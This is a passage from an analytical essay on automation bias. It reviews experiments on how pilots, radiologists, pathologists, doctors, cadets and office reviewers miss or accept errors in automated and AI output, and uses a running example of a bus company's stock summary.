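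If readers stop checking to save effort, they should check more when checking becomes easier or mistakes become more serious. They should also start checking again, at least for a while, after an error becomes public.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

People often respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. Suppose a report contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers misses 40 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 24 of the 40 errors the first missed, leaving 16. If their misses overlap, so that the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first missed, the second catches only 8, leaving 32.

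Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if both work hard. For example, two careful people who compare a summary with the same out-of-date table will both approve it. Suppose 30 of 100 errors look normal on the page, so neither reviewer can find them, and each independently misses one in seven of the other 70. Each reviewer then misses 40 errors, and about 31 get past both.

Reviewers may also relax because they know someone else is reviewing the same work. The first review reduces the chance that a line is wrong from 1% to 0.4%. With the same loss and cost as before, a second reviewer who finds 60% of the remaining errors saves 0.004 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £4.80 a line, slightly less than the £5 the check costs. The first reviewer, knowing that a second will follow, can do the same sum and get the same answer, and if both act on it, nobody checks. The stock summary goes to sixty people, any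 of whom could assume that one of the others has rung Northgate.

There is some early evidence from visual search that a second person may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together. The only attempt that improved detection of rare targets used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

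### How conclusions lose their evidence

Even an attentive reader with time to spare may have nothing to check a report against. In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) described how the people who see the evidence draw a conclusion from it and pass on only the conclusion. They called this uncertainty absorption, because doubts that were plain to the first person are lost along the way. The next person can't judge the conclusion on its merits and has to rely on their confidence in its source.

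The storekeeper at Northgate knows that the count is 24 but that someone may have scanned a box twice. The stock summary includes the 24 but not the doubt. In the weekly briefing, the figure becomes "brake stocks are adequate", and in the board paper, "maintenance is on schedule". Each statement is a fair reading of the one before it but is harder to check. The company needs such summaries because a board that received every scan from twelve depots would learn little from them.

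Uncertainty absorption also gives influence to whoever draws the first conclusion, because everyone above them works from it. If that person is an analyst, the director can call and ask how sure they are. When a language model turns the table into a sentence, there may be no one who had doubts and can recall them.

It follows that errors should survive more often the more people handle a report, and that the people with the most authority will be the worst placed to catch them, however diligent they are. A lighter workload would help an overloaded director, but not one who has only the board paper. That director needs provenance, the record of where each item came from and what was done to it.

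### Options that readers never see

A filter can go further than a summary and remove an option before anyone considers it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building as the target. The commander can approve or refuse it, but never sees the candidates that the system ranked lower. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this triage trap differs from automation bias, in which a person sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

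The distinction affects the remedy because training can make a commander more sceptical of the highlighted building but can't reveal targets missing from the screen. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show alternative targets, competing hypotheses or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

Talbert is right under the strict definition of automation bias, which requires that other information be available. For a reader who has only the filtered page, the detection rate d is zero, however carefully they read. But the information a filter removes often still exists elsewhere. In a training exercise that Talbert took part in, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to recognise a role-player who left by a side exit with lowered head and a simple disguise, and it gave that camera low priority. After another sensor suggested that the person had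 gone, an analyst rewound the footage and found them. The footage had been available all along, so the team had made an ordinary omission error, much like Skitka's students, who missed problems shown on the gauges when the aid gave no prompt.

Whether filtering counts as automation bias therefore depends on how hard it is to reach what the filter left out. If the commander could see the rejected targets with one click but never does, it is fair to call that over-trust. If the system has discarded them, whoever designed or approved the filter is responsible. Many routine reports fall in between. Eastfield's missing brake kits are still in the depot's own records, which any of the sixty readers could ask to see, but nothing in the report gives them a reason to ask.

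Filtering can also weaken the knowledge readers need to question it. Stein describes a hiring manager who lets an AI system summarise and rank hundreds of applicants. The manager reads fewer applications and gradually becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. The rejected applications are still on file, but the manager is less able to recognise one that should have been ranked at the top.

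### Bias or sensible economy?

Someone may skip a check because they decided it wasn't worth the time or because they never thought of it, and an observer can't tell which. Knowing that the person had a heavy workload doesn't help, because busy readers have both less attention to spare and more important things to do with their time.

The behaviour of Skitka's students is hard to reconcile with the view that people skip checks when checking isn't worth the effort. They followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, although they thought it less reliable than it was and only had to look at the gauges to check it. When the perceived chance of error (p) is so high and the effort of checking (c) so low, checking is worthwhile unless almost nothing depends on the answer. One could argue that little did depend on it because the flight was simulated, but inattention seems the simpler explanation.

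The director's position is different because checking the Northgate figure takes a round of phone calls and past errors have mostly stayed hidden. A director who reasons well from that experience will stop checking, even without any bias. Such reasoning probably accounts for more of the problem in routine reports than bias does. The decision can be reasonable given what the director knows and still be wrong for the company, which could find out the true error rate but hasn't.

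Making a check almost effortless would help to tell the explanations apart. Suppose the software printed the time of the last scan beside every figure. If effort was the obstacle, readers should begin to notice stale counts. If they still order transfers on Friday from a count dated Monday, inattention or deference is the likelier cause. Raising the stakes is another test, and experimenters have tried versions of both on people from pilots to military cadets. The cause matters to an organisation because the remedies differ. Readers who skip checks to save effort will respond to an accurate error rate and an easier check, but publishing the error rate won't help those who have stopped reading the page.

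## Experiments on following automated advice, from pilots to military cadets

### Cockpit experiments in the 1990s

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment on whether people monitor automation less well when its reliability is constant. Volunteers who were not pilots steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit, while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults. The volunteers had to step in when it missed one. For some of them, the computer corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between the two rates. When the rate was constant, volunteers caught about a third of the faults the computer missed, compared with about four fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults the computer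 missed, which fits the view that complacency comes from divided attention.

Later research found the same pattern, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). People made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The bus company's stock summary is the first kind, since almost every line is right every morning.

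Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999 that students with a monitoring aid made both omission and commission errors in a simulated flying task. Few later experiments have measured both kinds.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already reported errors similar to the students' among 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. In several events the automation failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude, and raised no alarm. The pilots missed about half of these failures. In another event, a message warned of an engine fire although the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

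No group in the experiment flew without automation, so we can't tell how many failures the pilots would have missed anyway. The false memories still matter to anyone investigating a mistake, because a person who says they checked the other evidence may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

### Radiologists and pathologists with wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medical imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the right rating. Its figures for average years of experience come from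 *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a report on the experiment by the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

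Experience helped, but even the veterans got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

These falls overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the cases correctly alone, right suggestions would have raised their score by about 17 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 20. The radiologists never rated the cases unaided, so we don't know how much of the fall wrong advice caused. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

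AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with heatmaps showing which parts of each image had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before forming their own opinion, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own opinion first, they still revised it towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%), so committing to an answer beforehand evidently protected them very little.

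Both rates fell by about half with the heatmaps. But everyone saw the heatmaps in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

Other experiments have found the strongest effects among novices. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial AI that marks aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries). In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. Working alone, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked places. With the AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 both with and without the AI. The AI also helped the novices find real aneurysms,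 raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan for that reason makes an error despite not believing the AI.

An unaided reading can also show that a mistake had little to do with the AI. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists examined 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without an AI tool. The tool missed an invasive cancer on six slides, so the pathologists received seriously wrong advice in 48 readings. They missed the cancer in 19 of these, but they had found it when working alone in only five of those 19. The other 14 misses were probably due to the difficulty of the slides. The tool had labelled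 all six of its wrong predictions as low-confidence, but less experienced pathologists still followed some of them. Even so, the pathologists' overall accuracy on invasive cancer rose from 90.2% to 92.7% with the tool.

If people stop checking because they are short of attention, time pressure should increase automation bias. When Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their tissue images, the pathology experts relied more on the AI for those images. They didn't switch from a right estimate to a wrong one more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

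### Cancers that the AI did not mark

All of these medical experiments gave people wrong advice. The effect of a missing warning is harder to study, and *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it on professionals. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, missing 14 cancers and raising false alarms on 14 healthy women. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

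The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the unmarked cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times a second without it. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect if they searched less thoroughly with the AI.

False alarms did not have this effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy women with the AI, compared with 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that software makers should prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

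Another possible explanation is that the readers demanded more evidence before recalling anyone for further tests in the second round, as people do when targets are rare. They recalled fewer women in both groups, those with unmarked cancers and those with false alarms. A comparison group of readers who read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown how much of the change was unrelated to the AI. Detected cancers fell more (32 points) than false recalls (18 points), so a general reluctance to recall probably isn't the whole explanation.

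### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Military experiments have mostly used simpler tasks and many more people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. After answering, they got advice in most rounds from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

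The curve in the title relates this switching to people's background in AI, measured by a score that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

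That may be right, but their measure counts every switch, whether towards a right answer or a wrong one. People with the highest scores may have been better at rejecting bad advice, or just more stubborn. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly. On average, respondents identified aircraft little better than chance, getting 2.65 of the five practice rounds right when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so much of the switching was probably sensible.

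Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves. The civilians switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

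Those are 143 of 1,592 rounds for the civilians and 20 of 516 for the cadets. The totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. The AI was right in about half of them, so nobody could make the error in those rounds. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI, the estimated rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. A harmful switch was impossible in some of these rounds too, because the person had already chosen the wrong answer.

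The main results of the recent experiments therefore have quite different denominators:

| Experiment | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Milan, in AuntMinnieEurope | 36.1% followed wrong advice | Readings with altered advice shown first |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About 7% switched from right to wrong | All estimates made with the AI |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 23% switched | All rounds with advice, right or wrong, from an AI or a person |
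| Kahn and colleagues | 9.0% of civilians' and 3.9% of cadets' answers switched to a wrong AI answer | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues, adjusted | 18.2% and 8.3% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |

The West Point paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This looks too high, because only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The paper counts advice as followed only when the person switched, so the 45% probably includes many rounds in which people already agreed with the AI.

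### Why training may not explain the cadets' result

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues didn't test the effect of the cadets' training, because no one assigned some cadets to receive it and others to go without. The researchers say they can't prove the training made the difference, but Defense One credits it in the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

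The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had much better reason to keep their first answers. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became far more familiar in between. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one selective American academy. The adjusted analysis accounts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

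A stronger background in AI made no significant difference to people's errors in the adjusted analysis, which suggests that knowing about AI is not what protected the cadets. Something else about military education might matter, such as practice at making decisions under pressure. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the result would be hard to extend to serving soldiers.

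The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had completed extensive testing as when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' behavior looks like good calibration, and it was a sensible response to the label, but they didn't know that the better-tested adviser was wrong just as often in this experiment.

It also isn't clear that the bias has much to do with machines. Neither the cadets nor the comparable civilians switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, people switched most often for a human adviser who had completed testing, but when testing was incomplete, they switched more often for the AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians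 wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The clinicians did equally badly with both. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary readiness to take advice. If so, warning people about AI in particular will help less than making all advice easier to check.

### Do experts resist the bias in their own work?

Someone identifying cartoonish aircraft in an online survey has little reason to try hard. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that such conditions cause much of the bias. They reviewed experiments with explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their recommendations, and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of those with bias had recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online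 tasks. These workers gain by finishing quickly, and they had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had given experts tasks that weren't part of their jobs. Three had tested experts on realistic versions of their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies without bias had done the same. (This breakdown adds up to ten studies with bias instead of nine, so the exact count is uncertain.)

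The radiology results suggest that experts can be misled by automated advice even on familiar tasks. In Dratsch's study, radiologists rated mammograms, and even the very experienced ones did badly when the suggestion was wrong. The British screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, yet they missed far more of the cancers the AI had not marked when they read with it than when they read without it.

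Ziadeh and Knoche's comparison also doesn't separate expertise from the kind of task. They note that most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which people find harder and can't confirm from the data in front of them. The experts may have done better partly because they could check the answer. Several of the expert studies are also small. Kim and colleagues found no effect among very experienced radiologists, but they tested only three.

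Even in Dratsch's experiment, no patient depended on the rating, but a large Swedish trial tested an AI in real breast screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the AI served as a third reader beside two radiologists for nearly 55,000 women from April 2021 to June 2022. The trade publication DOTmed reports that doctors recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only a radiologist had flagged. These doctors trusted the AI too little, since it was identifying cancer at a higher rate.

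In experiments, experts can also ignore good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors examining the gullet for early signs of cancer disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

The Swedish and British results are compatible, because a radiologist who is sceptical of an AI's alarms may still be reassured when it marks nothing. Skilled readers also have more to lose from such reassurance. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which older detection software raised the detection rate of the least able mammogram readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six most able by 14.5 points.

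Ziadeh and Knoche are probably right that results from crowd workers exaggerate how readily a professional would follow a wrong suggestion. Their objection is much weaker for omission errors, where the evidence from experienced readers is worrying but still thin. At the bus company, an experienced manager might well query an absurd shortage on the stock summary, but experience may help less in noticing that Eastfield's brake kits are missing from the summary.

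### What the experiments leave out

Most of the recent designs can't detect omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Studying omissions, as Skitka and Mosier did in the 1990s, is slower and more expensive than showing people a wrong suggestion and counting how many accept it.

Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in most routine reports. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set, and the AI was wrong on 47% of the British mammograms. Researchers need this many errors to have enough to measure. If only 1% of the suggestions had been wrong, each of Dratsch's radiologists would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

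It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors can make people suspicious, so they might follow a rare error from a reliable system more readily. The 1993 experiment suggests they do. But researchers also choose the errors they show, and a mistake designed to look plausible will probably fool more people than a typical one.

Disease is also more common in these tests than in routine screening. Half of the Milan mammograms showed cancer. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the share in North American screening at about 0.4%. People miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so these tests may make readers look more vigilant than they are in their usual work.

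The experiments are short, too. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey. The medical experiments often spread their sessions over several weeks so that people would forget the images, but this gave no one time to settle into a routine with the software. Dratsch's radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one could appear. The bus company's director has seen a year of correct stock summaries, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show how that affects a reader.

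## Experiments on checking AI-written text and machine-extracted data

Office staff often receive a finished draft, or a table that software has already filled in, and they can change it or pass it on. Researchers test these reviewers by planting errors in the drafts and tables.

### Emissions figures from company reports

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. For each table, participants judged whether a figure described as coming from an AI was correct for a given year and "scope". Scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and scope 3 its other indirect emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made with such tables.

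Everyone checked the same ten tables. The first three suggested figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Of the remaining seven, on which the results are based, four were wrong and three were correct. The researchers also randomly varied two other conditions. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Half of all participants could also win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth.

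People who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). After adjustment for age, attitudes and other factors, the two groups were about equally accurate. The extra effort therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That reluctance can still cost a company money. Suppose a report has 1,000 lines, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer misses two more errors than before but raises fifty fewer needless queries. The reviewer's accuracy rises by nearly five percentage points, but the company is worse off if the two errors cost more than the fifty queries.

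The bonus made no difference. People who skip checks to save effort should check more when there is more to gain, but this was a weak test of that idea because the bonus was small and nine in ten people couldn't win it. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong also made no difference, but three tables gave people very little experience of how accurate the suggestions were.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. But attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so the sceptics may have done better for another reason, such as being more patient with tables. The task also favoured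 sceptics because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure without reading it would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. In a report that is 99% right, a general tendency to reject figures would lower accuracy.

People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as one digit mistaken for another, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of conceptual errors, in which the figure broke a rule about what counts. The rules, printed at the bottom of every screen, required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an amount in tonnes, not a percentage.

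These percentages come from very few tables, so other tables could give quite different results. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so we don't know how many people would have made the conceptual errors unaided. Lack of knowledge certainly contributed to the errors. Only 21% of people correctly judged the suggested figure in a table from the company BlackBerry. The figure was right, but people needed to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why.

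### Doctors and drafted replies

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

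Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error in the AI-generated drafts, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

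Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four doctors per draft must have edited the message but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as reviewed would therefore overestimate how well its doctors were checking. Similarly, in the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of British general practitioners who use AI scribes said they correct nearly all of the notes, but the notes they correct may still contain errors they missed.

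The doctors missed the misspelt medicine at least 65% of the time, whereas Beck's participants caught 82% of slips. The difference probably comes from the task. Beck's participants looked at one figure at a time and had to say whether it was right. The doctors had a whole message to send, and nothing drew their attention to the medicine's name. A slip is easy to catch only when someone compares the specific word or number with something else.

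The doctors had an AI draft for every message, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one. Doctors may also be less willing to accept AI drafts at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all needed editing before they could be sent.

Doctors have little time to check AI-drafted replies to patients. Researchers at New York University found that a draft saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, and review and editing might cancel out the gain, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Few doctors could open a patient's record and compare it with the draft in 20 seconds. A Dartmouth study compared AI drafts with real replies from 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. The drafts were often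 too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that doctors would have to catch, Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. How long doctors spend catching them is a question for future work, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

### Checking extracted answers against the source

If checking takes too long, software can make the evidence for a claim easier to find. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in an experiment with 162 people. Each person checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife research, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched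 the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how often they accepted an answer: 71.5% of the time with the full article, 64.7% with the passages and 86.5% with the explanation. From these figures we can work out roughly how many errors each group caught. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. Acceptance counts the right answers they accepted and the wrong ones they accepted too. Subtracting acceptance (A) from accuracy (C) removes the right answers, and with 30% of answers wrong, the detection rate is

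d = (C − A + 0.3) / 0.6

| Evidence shown | Time per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Right answers rejected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

People given the AI explanation caught only about two errors in five. Irons and colleagues found that they were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either of the other groups. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, although it was the same AI for everyone. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy might still choose the explanation, because it cut the average time for correct judgments by nearly half and lowered accuracy by five points.

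This was a harsh test of AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes produced objections despite this instruction. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more.

The passages look like the best choice here, since they saved time and people caught at least as many errors with them as with the full article. But people with the passages also rejected more correct answers than those with the full article, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. At the same rates, in a 1,000-line report containing ten errors, people with passages would catch eight errors and query about 160 correct lines, while those with the full source would catch seven and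 query about 90.

The effect of the evidence also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of evidence. For lists and summaries that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They also seemed to do better than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. People with passages saw only three paragraphs, so they couldn't tell what a summary had left out from the rest of the article.

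### AI search in military intelligence

At the Bundeswehr University in Munich, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps people write a briefing (*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*). They gave 29 soldiers, all students on an intelligence course, 50 news articles and half an hour to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and estimate how likely various claims were. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles, and labelled names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

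Seven experienced military analysts, working without the AI functions or a time limit, supplied the answers that counted as correct. The soldiers with AI came closer to these answers overall, and their likelihood estimates were also closer to the analysts'. The improvement was clearest on questions with a short factual answer. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that required an argument. The soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgments than those without it.

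In this small experiment, the soldiers with AI gave better answers than the soldiers without it in the same time. Both groups took 30 minutes, which was the limit, so comparing them doesn't show that AI saved time. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that it could, because the experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

The experiment also included two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the right answer was none. The AI search, which attached references to its answers, got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. A reader could easily miss this fault. The researchers did not report how many soldiers copied these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they checked.

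The soldiers did notice more obvious faults. Three said they had planned to use the name labels to find relevant articles but gave up because the labels were sometimes wrong. For example, some people were labeled as places. The soldiers had no similar sign that the answers to the trap questions might be wrong.

### When AI fails at something easy

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who see an AI make a silly mistake trust it less with everything else. The 577 American adults in the study first watched a tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the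 right diagram.

More failures led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones ($0.23 compared with $0.25), although the researchers had expected them to. In a follow-up analysis, the difference did appear among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI and had seen five failures.

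The bids also fell less than the failures would justify. With a $0.50 reward, the expected reward is 45 cents for a tool that succeeds nine times in ten and 25 cents for one that succeeds half the time. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Part of the gap may be because people had to write their own instructions in the second stage and expected to do worse with any version of the tool. Still, they knew the tool's record, since they had just watched every failure and seen a summary of the results.

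Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use a tool, and someone can keep using a tool while checking it more carefully. But their result does not support the hope that an obvious mistake in one line of a report will make readers much more suspicious of the rest.

### Why a neat page hides conceptual errors

A slip usually leaves two things that don't match. If a table gives 533 tonnes and the sentence above it gives 553, a reader can find the error by comparing them, without knowing what the number means. A conceptual error may leave no mismatch to find. Suppose a director wants to know how many brake kits Northgate can spare, and the stock summary lists 24. There are 24 on the shelf, but mechanics have reserved 20 of them for buses already in the workshop. The figure is correctly labelled and matches both the record and the shelf, so checking it against them wouldn't reveal that only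 four kits are unreserved.

Good formatting strengthens the effect. Readers can see from a heading and a unit what a figure is supposed to be, and few will check that it is. When a person types a report in a hurry, spelling mistakes and faulty reasoning may well occur together, so the misspellings give readers some warning. AI-written text is usually tidy whether or not its reasoning is sound.

There is some evidence that readers edit such text less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), researchers edited summaries of scientific papers to prepare them for submission. When they didn't know who had written a summary, they changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, often because they found the AI-written ones more readable. When they knew the source, they edited both by a similar amount. The experiment measured edits, not missed errors, and the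 AI-written summaries may have needed less work. None of these experiments put the same conceptual error in both a tidy and an untidy document, which would be the direct test.

AI reviewers have similar trouble, so human inattention can't be the whole explanation. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), they caught 40 to 50% of factual errors but less than 20% of contextual ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. A reviewer needs information that isn't in the text to find either a contextual error or an omission.

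Experts have that knowledge but don't always use it. Beck's participants probably couldn't recognise some of the conceptual errors even after reading the rules. Biro's doctors knew what ketoacidosis was, but 15 of the 20 still let the reply about a stomach bug through. Similarly, radiologists' experience only partly protected them from wrong advice in the experiments on radiology. No experiment here gave experts and the public the same document, so the doctors' lower detection rate doesn't show that experts are worse reviewers.

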